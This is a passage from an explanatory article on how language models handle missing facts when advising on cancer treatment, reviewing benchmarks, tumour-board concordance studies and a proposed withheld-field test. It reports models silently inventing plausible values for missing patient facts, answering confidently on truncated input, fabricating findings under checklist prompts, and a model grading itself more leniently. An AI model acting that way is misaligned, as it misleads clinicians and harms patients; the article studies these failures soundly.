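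The researchers gave eight models cases in which the missing items could change the result and cases in which they could not, using only scores that each model had explained correctly. With complete information and a plain prompt, every model was right at least 93% of the time. When the missing items could change the result, GPT-5.2 answered "unable to determine" in only 11% of cases, and the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 64%. In 102 of 125 wrong answers that came with written reasoning, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item. Telling the models to admit uncertainty improved their results on these undecidable cases but worsened them on cases they could have decided despite the gap. Llama 4 Maverick rose to 86% on the former and fell from 81% to 62% on the latter.

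The group concluded that this kind of reasoning is "fundamentally difficult" for LLMs, but its follow-up, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), suggests otherwise. Models were shown pairs of cases, both with missing items, and asked which case contained enough information to decide. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34.2% of the 120 pairs with reasoning off and in 1.7% with reasoning at its highest setting. This task is easier than advising on a patient, however, because the prompt supplies the scoring rules and tells the model that one of the cases lacks information needed to decide.

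The follow-up also found that adding one more relevant fact to the undecidable case raised some models' error rates, even though the case remained undecidable. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, from 10.0% to 24.2%. GPT-5.5's rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, which could be chance. Some models apparently treat a large amount of relevant information as sufficient. This matters for long cancer records such as the invented patient's, which contains plenty of relevant information, including stage, scans and past drugs, but lacks the one fact that decides between pump and tablets.

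### Why a better model cannot supply the fact

Models are improving quickly, so a hospital might expect the next one to cope with thin records. There is a short argument against this:

1. A model's advice depends only on its training and on what it receives about the patient.
2. Two patients can have the same record and differ in a fact that nobody recorded.
3. The better treatment can depend on that fact.
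4. A model that makes one unconditional recommendation will therefore treat both patients alike, and will be wrong about one of them.

The first premise holds even for a model with a perfect medical library because, as *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) points out, a knowledge base has no access to history that a patient did not provide. The second holds because another woman of 71 could have the same scans and notes but live with a daughter who has learned to disconnect the pump. The third follows from the pump itself.

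The argument also gives an upper limit on accuracy. If a share p of the patients with a given record have help at home, a model that recommends one treatment without asking can be right, on average, for at most a share equal to the larger of p and 1 − p of them. Suppose 80 out of 100 such patients have help. A weak model might choose correctly for 60 of the 100, and an excellent one for 80, by recommending the pump every time. To do better than 80, somebody has to find out which patients have no help.

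A more capable model is still useful because it is more likely to identify that the advice depends on help at home and to request the missing information. But it cannot work out the answer from a record that does not contain it.

### What a model can infer from traces

The second premise is the one open to challenge. No two real records are the same, and a fact nobody wrote down may still leave traces in the rest of the record. The invented patient's address is 90 km from the hospital. She may have missed appointments when the buses were not running, or given a neighbour as her emergency contact. A capable model could put such details together better than a busy oncologist.

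Traces of a missing fact elsewhere in the record help a model estimate it, but usually not with certainty. Suppose again that 20 patients in 100 have no help at home, and that 60% of those 20 name a neighbour as their emergency contact, against 10% of the other 80. Then 12 patients without help and eight with help have named a neighbour, so a patient who names a neighbour has a 60% chance of having no help. That is three times the starting figure and a good reason to telephone her, but a poor reason to take her off the pump, because eight of the 20 patients who named a neighbour can manage it.

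The growth of the liver deposit is recorded in scans, so software can measure it instead of guessing. The measurement can still be misleading. Caroline Chung, a radiation oncologist and chief data officer at MD Anderson, notes in *Dr Chung on Valuing AI Tools and Accounting for Data Uncertainty in Oncology* (2026) that lesions can appear or disappear depending on how the machine acquired the scan, and that a negative genetic result may mean only that the biopsy needle hit an unrepresentative part of the tumour. Scans also don't show social circumstances such as whether a patient lives with anyone, though a CT scan can show that she has lost muscle.

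Reasons for treatment leave the weakest traces in the record. A model given the note "stable disease, change to capecitabine" can infer a plausible reason, but it would infer the same one for every patient with that note.

Whether to act on an inference depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that the inference is correct, H the harm if somebody acts on it wrongly, and C the cost of asking. Acting without asking makes sense only if

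(1 − q) × H < C.

If a wrong guess about the pump is 100 times as bad as having to make a phone call, the inference must be more than 99% certain to justify not phoning, and somebody must have checked that 99% against patients' own answers. Where a mistake would do little harm, a 60% guess is enough, so the hospital can use it to decide whom a nurse should ring first or to offer transport that a patient is free to refuse. In an emergency, when the patient cannot speak and no relative is present, the doctor may have only the best available inference. In all these cases, the software should label the inference as one, so that the next reader doesn't mistake it for something the patient said.

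### Do models notice that something is gone?

Models are much better at using what is in a text than at detecting what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify material removed from a document, and they did poorly. They did substantially better when a marker was inserted where the material had been. The likely reason is that attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to relate parts of a text to each other, cannot act on a passage that isn't there. This suggests that writing "help at home: not recorded" in a hospital record may work better than leaving the line out.

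The same weakness affects software that checks clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a consultation whose transcript included an examination finding. An LLM that judged each note as a whole passed the complete note and two versions from which the researchers had removed the finding. A second method, which checked the note against one fact at a time, identified the missing finding.

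*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the rest to four models. When models from the other companies judged the replies, Claude Opus 4.8 had answered confidently as if nothing were missing in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, in 33%. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, its figure was only 14%.

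The true rates of insufficiently cautious replies may be higher, because clinicians were generally stricter than the AI judges. In a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges rated between 66% and 84% as appropriately cautious, while two independent doctors rated 52% and 70% that way. However, the messages were cut crudely. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 still contained enough information to answer. A message that stops mid-word also gives a model an obvious hint that something is missing, whereas the invented patient's record reads as though it were complete.

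Models also sometimes answer examination questions when the patient's details are missing. Afrasyab deleted the patient's description from 100 questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The models still picked a specific medical answer 10% to 20% of the time. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used 500 medical questions and found that some models kept giving highly confident answers when the correct answer was not available.

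Most experiments that withhold facts from a model concern diagnosis. *MedClarify* (2026), for instance, hid one category of information at a time, including social history, and an LLM's diagnoses became less accurate. Whether a patient has help at home seldom affects which disease she has, but it can affect how she should be treated. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the decisions of a tumour board. It gave models 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and asked them to label the proposal as supported, partly supported, unsupported or lacking information. Sixty cases lacked something essential, such as the stage, the ECOG score or past treatment. The most accurate LLM set-up recognised 58% of the cases that lacked information.

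It did worse on another 60 cases, in which the drug suited the tumour but a doctor needed to review the proposal first, for example because the patient had an ECOG score of 3. It called 31 of these proposals supported, 29 unsupported and none partly supported, although the prompt defined that last label and it is the right one for conditional advice. The LLMs were versions of GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may well do better. A program with fixed rules labelled 93% of the same 60 cases correctly, but the team that built the test also wrote the rules.

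A system can give conditional advice if its developers design it to. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists several possible treatments, the conditions each one requires, and what to do if those conditions aren't met. One case was a 68-year-old on constant oxygen, with scarred lungs and a suspected recurrence. The system put cautious local radiotherapy first, kept stronger treatment as an option if tests showed that the lungs could tolerate it, and gave gentler radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback.

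In an offline study, 250 doctors wrote treatment plans for 40 such cases. Their plans averaged 53 points out of 100 without help, 61 with a search tool that used the same knowledge base, and 66 with the system. AI judges scored each plan by how many of the experts' requirements it mentioned. The system's developer employs several of the researchers, and the team had already used all the cases during development or evaluation. The system is better at listing conditions than at linking treatments to them. When the researchers changed the conditions in 48 test scenarios, only 13 of the outputs met all the requirements for these links, and 12 had a clear gap.

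### Nasopharyngeal cancer, phase by phase

The largest recent test of models on real cancer records is NPC-RubricBench, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. It covers 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which grows in the upper throat behind the nose, at two Chinese hospitals. The researchers divided care into six phases, picked 941 decision points, and gave 30 models only the information that doctors had at each point. An LLM marked the answers against 17,688 patient-specific criteria that specialists had reviewed.

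One group of criteria, called status determination, covers whether the model correctly judges both the patient's current state and whether the evidence is sufficient for the decision. The table gives the share of criteria that the 30 models together failed.

| Phase | Needed decision left out | Decision wrong | Judgement of state or evidence left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up (tests before diagnosis and treatment) | 33.4% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
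| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% | 3.4% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% | 29.0% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% | 26.2% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% | 14.0% |

During work-up, a model can seek a missing fact by recommending a test, so the 33.4% measures how often the models failed to do this. They usually proposed a biopsy and scans but left out preparations for treatment such as a hepatitis B test, checks of organ function, or hearing and dental examinations. In staging they seldom left anything out, but their answers were often wrong, partly because they counted doubtful lymph nodes as cancer. Counting a doubtful node as cancer is close to silently assuming a value.

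Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.1 left out 1.9% of the needed work-up decisions, while Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, left out 27.7%. Even GPT-5.1 got 29.4% of its staging decisions wrong. Newer models are already in use, and the work-up problem in particular looks solvable with better models.

The wording of the question also mattered. In the main test, each question named the task, such as determining the stage. The researchers also tried a broad version that asked the model only to assess the patient's current status and determine the next step. Decision scores fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one work-up case, the answer to the broad question omitted the biopsy, the search for distant spread and routine blood tests, all of which the answer to the narrower question had included. The researchers note that the marking criteria came from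 the narrower task, so a lower score does not always mean a wrong answer. But busy doctors will ask many broad questions, such as "What should she have next?"

A detailed checklist raised decision scores for 28 models, by a median of only 2.2 points, but answers also became less faithful to the record in 28 models. Asking a model for more details can evidently lead it to invent them. One response to a checklist, for example, reported an inflamed gullet that nobody had confirmed.

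One limit of the benchmark is that Zhang and colleagues excluded decision points where indispensable evidence was missing, though they kept incomplete records that reflected real clinical uncertainty. A patient like the invented one would still be included, because nothing in her record shows that a deciding fact is missing. Another limit is that people also find it hard to judge whether evidence is sufficient. The three clinicians who checked the marking agreed on 84% of all criteria but on only 69% of those about the patient's state and the evidence.

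### A fact in the prompt may still have no effect

Recording a missing fact helps only if the model then uses it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models use patients' preferences. Basu took two case descriptions from care notes, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. He added one of 12 statements to each, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, or no preference at all. Four models then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

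All four models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which does not match its own figures. Where Basu had predicted a direction, the models moved that way in 62.5% to 100% of cases. Asking the model to score each option against the patient's wishes raised GPT-5.2's share from 50% to 62.5%, or one more statement out of eight.

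It is hard to say how worrying this is, because nobody established how far the advice should have moved, and for some preferences a small change may be right. The ratings also came from the models themselves, and there were only two cases. Still, the results show that a sentence acknowledging the patient's wishes is not evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation. A model told that the invented patient lives alone could mention this sympathetically and still recommend the pump.

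Models sometimes overlook a fact that is in the record. *RxEval* (2026) examined 137 cases in which a model had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list. Repeating the list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of them, so in those cases the models could use the allergy information but had overlooked it. In *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 17 models answered questions about real pregnancies, once with the relevant facts picked out for them and once with the full record up to that point. Accuracy was 7.6 to 22.7 points lower with the full record. The study used mostly small or fast models, and larger ones might lose less accuracy.

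A model can also misread the information it is given. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the specialists found the models useful for checking whether a submission was complete, but reported that each model made factual errors for four patients. One error was mistaking a biopsy for an operation that had left tumour behind.

### How clinicians respond to confident advice

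The clinician is supposed to catch what the model misses. The invented patient's own oncologist would, because the patient told the oncologist about the pump. A colleague covering the clinic has only the record and the model's advice, and neither includes what she said about the pump.

Experiments suggest that doctors catch some bad advice but are easily reassured. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

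In 48 cases a doctor had been right and the model wrong. Doctors who judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged whether the sources fitted, so some may have been wavering already. But the difference is large, and it matters when a fact is missing. If a model recommended the pump and cited a guideline for metastatic colon cancer, the citation would be genuine and would support the advice, but the guideline would not include the fact that this patient has nobody to disconnect the pump.

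Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were also shown a visual explanation. Neither experiment used advice that was wrong because the record was incomplete. Such advice would probably be harder to catch, since every statement in it could be true.

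### A withheld-field test

A hospital can test how a particular model handles missing facts by removing one fact at a time from the hospital's own records and comparing the model's answers. Staff have to complete the records first, because the test needs cases in which the facts are known. The invented patient, for example, could be included only after somebody had asked her oncologist why she changed to tablets.

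1. Choose past cases, perhaps 40, and for each one list the facts that could affect treatment. *CLExEval* (2026) offers a model for this step, since its clinicians ranked the most important clues in 40 cases and removed them in order.
2. Pick five facts per case, such as help at home, performance status, the size of each deposit, kidney function and the reason for the last change of drug. Two clinicians decide, before seeing any output, whether a different value would change the treatment.
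3. Make one version of the case without each fact, and check for leaks. *PSEBench* (2026), a test on reports of safety incidents, sets two useful rules: the remaining text must not give the removed fact away, and it must leave at least one other answer possible. Deleting "lives alone" achieves nothing if a nurse's note says that she has nobody to help her.
4. Ask the model the question that doctors really ask, with no hint that anything is missing.
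5. Count how often it flags the gap and how often its advice changes.

With 40 cases and five facts there are 200 reduced versions. Invented results might look like this:

| Version lacks | Gap flagged | No flag, advice changed | No flag, advice unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that decides the treatment (120 versions) | 78 | 24 | 18 |
| A fact that does not (80 versions) | 16 | 4 | 60 |

This model flags 65% of the gaps that matter, with a margin of error of at least nine points either way, and 20% of those that don't. The hospital needs the second figure because a model that flagged every gap would score 100% on both. The 24 silent changes are the most dangerous result, because in each one the model would have given different advice if it had known the missing fact, and the doctor received no warning.

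The 18 answers may have stayed the same because the model had defaulted to a value that happened to be true, or because it does not use the fact even when somebody supplies it. To find out which, the hospital can reverse the fact, for example by replacing "lives alone" with "daughter trained to disconnect the pump", and run the case again. If the advice still does not change, the model is not using the fact, and recording it more carefully will not help until the model does.

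Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run each complete case several times to see how often the advice changes when nothing is missing. It should report the results for each fact separately, because the average could look respectable even if the model's answers always included a question about kidney function and never one about help at home. Running the model costs little. The main expense is the clinicians' time, which is just under seven hours each for 200 judgements at two minutes per judgement. Those judgements remain valid when the supplier changes the model, so repeating the test takes far less work.

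## What agreement with a tumour board shows

Most tests of AI treatment advice measure concordance, the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation matches that of the tumour board or the treating doctor. They do not remove facts from a case to see what changes. Concordance is easy to measure because hospitals already have the board's decisions on file. But it counts those decisions as correct even when the board relied on information the model was not given.

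### How researchers make the comparison

Researchers usually take cases that a board has already discussed, summarise each one, paste the summary into the model with a standard prompt, and compare the answer with the board's decision. The 2026 review by Konzmann and colleagues covers 31 such studies with 3,845 patients, and 29 of the studies were retrospective.

Different people write the summary in different studies. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the models received the form that doctors fill in to register a patient for the board, including the question they want it to answer. *Precision oncology meets Generative AI* (Dehdab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used registration letters for 99 patients with gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a type of sarcoma that grows in the digestive tract. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making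 for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used reformatted documents that staff had prepared before the meeting, for 107 patients with bile duct or pancreatic cancer. For *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), researchers in Ankara compiled a package for each of 300 patients after the board had decided.

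These summaries cover the tumour much better than the patient's life. Jo and colleagues list age, sex, scans, biopsy results and blood tests as the models' input, but not performance status. Unusually, they also classified whether each patient had a caregiver, based on who came to the meeting and where the patient lived. Seven of the 107 had none. Caregiver status is not on the list of inputs either, so the models would have received the same kind of summary for a woman living alone as for one whose husband came to the meeting with her.

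The agreement rate also depends on what counts as a match. In the head and neck study, Google's gemma-3-12b agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of 17 patients (94%), but its first-choice treatment matched the board's in only six (35%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation for seven patients and suggested more examinations instead, which the study counted as disagreement. Some of those examinations were unnecessary, but a sensible request for a missing fact would also have counted as disagreement.

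A common decision can make concordance look impressive. Chemotherapy was the board's choice for 77 of the 107 patients in the study by Jo and colleagues, so a program that recommended it every time would have scored 72.0%. On their first answers, three of the four models did worse than that, and GPT-4o beat it by one patient. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

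where p₀ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected if the model and the board each kept their usual mix of recommendations but assigned them to patients at random. For GPT-4o, p₀ was 72.9% and pₑ works out at about 52%, which gives a kappa of 0.43. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Measuring agreement from a single answer can also mislead. Jo and colleagues asked each question four times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the board in 48.6% of cases on its first answer, but in 66.3% when they used its most frequent answer and left out ties. The model with the highest agreement also changed, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro. Only nine of the 31 studies in the review tested whether a model gave the same answer when asked again. In one of them, ChatGPT was fully consistent for 32% of questions about breast cancer patients.

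The table shows how much the definitions differ. The melanoma study, *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), covers 151 patients at a hospital in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina.

| Study | Models and when the researchers used them | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, 17 patients | gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, both released in 2025 | Same first-line treatment | 35% and 41% |
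| Dehdab and colleagues, 99 patients | ChatGPT-5 and Qwen3, October to December 2025 | Full marks on every applicable criterion | 52.5% and 48.5% |
| Jo and colleagues, 107 patients | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from November 2025 to May 2026 | Same first step, out of five categories | 48.6% to 72.9% on first answers |
| Colorectal, 300 patients | Gemini 2.5, December 2025 to January 2026 | Same treatment category, out of six | 85.0% |
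| Babic and colleagues, 151 patients | ChatGPT-5 Thinking, October 2025 | An oncologist agrees that the advice fits the board's | 93.5% of ratings |

Newer models have since replaced all of these and would probably do better on cases where the summary contains the information the board used. The 93.5% for melanoma and the 52.5% for stromal tumours both come from versions of GPT-5, but they measure such different things that they don't show the model is better at melanoma.

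### From 94% down to 20%

The highest rates of agreement in the review come from common cancers with detailed guidelines. GPT-4o matched a breast cancer board in 93.9% of cases when the prompt followed the guidelines, and a prostate cancer study reported 93%. Breast cancer also had some of the lowest rates, partly because some studies used GPT-3.5 and loosely written prompts. Its rates ranged from 16% to 94% across 11 studies. In lung and other chest cancers, agreement was 76%.

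Sarcoma cases were harder for the models. One study gave the same cases to 21 specialist centres and several LLMs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to Babic and colleagues, the models matched the centres' most frequent recommendation in only 20% to 60% of cases. Konzmann and colleagues describe a "complexity gap" between routine and difficult cases, but warn that it comes from comparing studies with different models, prompts and scoring. No study in the review varied the difficulty of cases while keeping everything else the same.

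Some of the disagreement came from context that the prompt left out. In an earlier breast cancer study from Tuzla, the model often disagreed with the board because the summary it was given did not mention a patient's frailty or the limits of what the hospital could offer, which the doctors already knew. The review lists this as a recurring source of disagreement but does not estimate how many mismatches it explains. For brain tumours, ChatGPT-4 tended to recommend treatment in borderline cases, including for older or frail patients whom specialists might have chosen to observe.

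Local resources affected the judges as well as the boards. The four oncologists in the melanoma study worked at hospitals with different access to immunotherapy, and those with less access tended to rate recommendations for it as less applicable. Babic and colleagues decided not to make the four agree, because the same recommendation can be practical in one hospital and useless in another.

The review's quality checks give more reason for caution. Only eight of the 31 studies hid from the assessors whether advice came from the model or the board, and 14 openly did not. Only four separated serious disagreements from trivial ones, so in most of the others a small change in dose could count as much as a missed operation. Concordance was also higher in studies that selected simpler cases, such as early-stage or previously untreated cancers.

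### The Korean liver cancer registry

By far the largest comparison is between the models' recommendations and the treatment patients received, rather than a board's decisions. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, used a national registry of Koreans diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 data on 13,614 patients, including tumour size and number, spread, liver function and ECOG score. They also gave the models the guidelines from the year of each diagnosis and the dates when two newer drug treatments became available in Korea.

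Each model had to name exactly one treatment per patient, which ruled out conditional advice. Two liver specialists then judged whether that treatment was in the same category as the treatment given. Gemini matched in 32.7% of cases, ChatGPT in 31.1% and Claude in 26.8%.

Even a model that always gave good advice would not have scored 100%, because some patients refuse treatment or become too ill for it. In advanced disease, ChatGPT's most common mismatch was to recommend the drug sorafenib for patients who had received only supportive care, of whom there were 670. It recommended a similar drug, lenvatinib, for another 187 such patients. These two groups make up about a quarter of its 3,270 mismatches at that stage. The registry cannot show how many of these patients had declined a drug that their doctor had also recommended.

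The researchers then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched a model's advice and those whose treatment did not. The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for recorded facts. A ratio below 1 means that patients whose treatment matched the advice had a lower risk of death.

| Stage | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
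| C (advanced) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

This pattern could arise without any effect of the advice, through the confounding by indication that also misleads models trained on past treatments, so it is weak evidence that doctors should follow the models in early disease and ignore them in advanced disease. In stage A, the models often recommended surgery or destroying the tumour with heat, and doctors tended to reserve these for patients with healthier livers. Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice had higher levels of albumin, a protein that the liver makes, and were about three years younger, so a match was partly a sign that the patient was fit for surgery.

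In stage C, the models mostly recommended drugs or supportive care. Doctors often treated the liver tumour directly instead when the liver still worked well and the cancer had not spread beyond it. The cancer had spread outside the liver in 62.4% of patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice, compared with 23.7% of the others. The survival pattern remained after the researchers weighted the groups to balance the recorded facts, but weighting cannot balance unrecorded ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice.

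The registry also leaves out influences on treatment, including patients' preferences, whether a surgeon could operate and how well a patient would tolerate complications. It does not record where in the liver each tumour lay, and it cannot account for the "psychosocial or logistical circumstances" that often guide a board.

Missing facts explain only part of the disagreement, because the doctors and the models also gave different weight to the same facts. The models did receive data on liver function. In the researchers' analysis, stage was the best predictor of both the doctors' and the models' choices. After that, the doctors' choices depended most on platelet count and blood clotting, which worsen as the liver fails, while the models' choices depended more on the size, number and invasion of the tumours.

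The researchers also excluded 6,160 of the original 19,774 patients (31%), including 2,842 with missing laboratory results and 168 with no ECOG score. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform on less complete records.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

When a model and a board disagree, either may have made a mistake, both options may be defensible, or the board may have had information that the model lacked. Any of these could explain a disagreement over the invented patient.

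| Explanation | How it could happen with the invented patient |
|---|---|
| The model erred | It receives both liver measurements but advises no change because the note says "stable disease" |
| The board erred | Nobody at the meeting mentions the liver growth, and the model recommends discussing local treatment |
| Both options are defensible | She has a trained relative at home, so the pump and the tablets would both be reasonable |
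| The board knew something more | The board chooses tablets because she lives alone, and the model, which has no information about her home, recommends the pump |

A concordance study would record all four as the same failure. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow the case through the meeting:

1. Export the summary from the record the day before the meeting, and save the model's answer before the board discusses the case.
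2. Ask an observer to write down every fact that comes up in the meeting but is missing from the summary, along with the options that the board rejects.
3. Show the summary and both recommendations, without labels, to specialists from other hospitals, and ask whether each recommendation is acceptable.
4. Give the specialists the observer's extra facts and ask again. Run the model again with those facts too.

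If the specialists reject the model's advice after reading only the summary, the model was wrong. If they accept it at first but reject it after seeing the extra facts, the board knew something relevant that the summary left out. If they still accept both recommendations after seeing the extra facts, both are defensible, and if they still reject the board's, the board was wrong. Rerunning the model with the extra facts is the reverse of the withheld-field test, and shows whether the model can use those facts.

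Konzmann and colleagues describe no study with this full design. None of the 2026 comparisons used all of it either, but several used part of it. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) came closest in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*. They checked the advice of the board and GPT-5.4 Thinking against German guidelines for 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. A surgical oncologist who had not seen the board's advice compared the model's advice with the guideline. The board's advice and the model's each matched the guideline fully in 21 cases (70%), though not always the same ones.

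| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

The paper gives the 17 and the two totals, and the other three numbers can be calculated from them. In the four cases where only the model departed from the guideline, it most likely made an error or chose an option that the guideline leaves open, and the researchers rated only one of these departures as major. The four cases where only the board departed are harder to interpret, because the board might have overlooked the guideline or had a good reason to set it aside, and we can't tell which from the guideline.

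The case summaries listed no other illnesses for 21 of the 30 patients. These patients may have been otherwise healthy, or their other illnesses may have been left out. The model followed the guideline in eight of the nine cases with other illnesses listed and in 13 of the 21 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if incomplete summaries led to worse advice.

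A board can also look for its own mistakes. In the head and neck study, the ethics committee let members change a decision after reading the models' advice only if a model had raised something they had overlooked or misjudged. They changed one decision, after gemma-3-12b pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan. With only 17 patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The researchers calculate that a study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement reliably. People are also reluctant to overturn a decision they have just made, so this method probably misses some errors.

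Assessors can also compare the two recommendations. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a prospective blinded study of 106 cases at a hospital in Hyderabad, India, using GPT-4 or GPT-5. The model and the board agreed fully on 54.7% of cases and disagreed completely on 12.3%. In the remaining cases, which matched partially, assessors preferred the AI's advice in about 21 and the board's in 14. That split could be chance, but it shows that a mismatch does not always mean the model was wrong. The assessors' preferences are reliable only if they knew the board's reasons. Anyone who did not know that the invented patient lived alone would think the pump was a good choice for her.

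The sarcoma study with 21 centres is better for identifying defensible disagreement, because it shows how far boards differ among themselves. If 11 centres recommend surgery first and ten recommend chemotherapy first, a model that recommends chemotherapy counts as wrong even though ten expert boards agree with it. Jo and colleagues approached the same question by recording how confident the board was in its decisions. All four models disagreed with the board in 17 of the 107 cases, and this was much more common when the board's confidence was low. Only seven cases were in the low-confidence group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

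If missing facts caused most of the mismatches in the study by Dehdab and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and Qwen3 should have tended to fail on the same patients. ChatGPT-5 fell short of a perfect score in 47 cases and Qwen3 in 51. Both fell short in 22 cases, close to the 24 or so expected by chance. This suggests that the mismatches came more from errors by the individual models than from a shared gap in the letters. The evidence is limited because two models can fill the same gap with different guesses, and because the researchers had set out to exclude cases that lacked key information.

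None of these studies had an observer record what the board said. Boards seldom write down their reasons, so researchers who start from old records cannot reconstruct the fourth explanation. Adding an observer to a prospective study would take little extra work, since a board may spend only a few minutes on each patient.

### When the summary contains the answer

Agreement can also be misleadingly high. A person who writes a summary after the meeting may unintentionally include the facts that led to the decision and leave out those that pointed elsewhere. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, because the question then contains information about the answer. If a researcher who knows that the invented patient changed to tablets writes "lives alone, unable to manage pump", almost any current model will recommend tablets. The model would match the board by following a strong hint that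 is missing from her actual record.

The example prompt in the melanoma study shows how hard leakage can be to rule out. It describes a 76-year-old woman and lists removal of the melanoma, a second operation and removal of lymph nodes under "treatment done". The study covered newly diagnosed patients at the meeting that set their first treatment, and the board chose surgery alone for 102 of the 151. If the woman had her operations on the board's advice, the prompt contained the board's answer. If she had them before the meeting, the board mainly had to decide whether she needed further treatment, which is an easier question.

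A summary can also contain clues to a decision that nobody has made yet. A referring doctor who expects surgery may ask the board "Is the tumour resectable?", and the head and neck models received the doctor's question along with the case. Test results can give similar clues. Hospitals often order a heart scan before giving a drug that can damage the heart, so a model may infer the treatment from the scan before any doctor has written it down.

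The evidence on how much leakage raises concordance is mixed. The Ankara researchers compiled their packages after the decisions and reported 85.0% concordance. In the study by Jo and colleagues, staff had prepared the summaries beforehand, and concordance was at most 74.8%, even with newer models. Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but the cancers, categories and prompts also differed. For example, Gemini 2.5 had the full text of an American guideline in its prompt, and the models in the other study did not.

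The best evidence against a large effect comes from blood cancers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) describes HemaGuide, software that combines an LLM with guideline flowcharts and more than 2,000 past tumour board discussions. It matched the board's decision in 81.8% of 555 cases at a second hospital. In a one-month silent trial, where it processed live cases without influencing care, it matched the decision for 82.8% of 64 consecutive patients. Nobody preparing a live case can know what the board will decide, and the two figures are similar, so hindsight does not seem to have raised the first one much. However, the silent trial's margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and a live case can still reflect what the referring doctor expects.

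Assessors who already know the board's decision can also raise concordance. In the colorectal study, two senior members of the board that had made the decisions judged the models' advice, without knowing which model had written it. They rated 81.7% of Gemini's recommendations as fully matching the board's and 83.7% as safe. Assuming they rated every full match as safe, they considered only about six of the other 55 recommendations safe. Some of the rest may have been risky, but doctors from another hospital might have found more of them acceptable.

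The most direct test would give the same model two summaries of each patient, one that the hospital exported before the meeting and one that a researcher wrote afterwards. If the model matched the board for 70 of 100 patients with the early summaries and 84 with the later ones, the rewriting would account for the 14-point difference. Some of that increase could be legitimate, because a later writer may add a fact that the board heard at the meeting, such as the problem with the pump. An observer's notes would show which added facts were available to the board and which came only from knowing the decision. None of the 2026 comparisons tested both versions.

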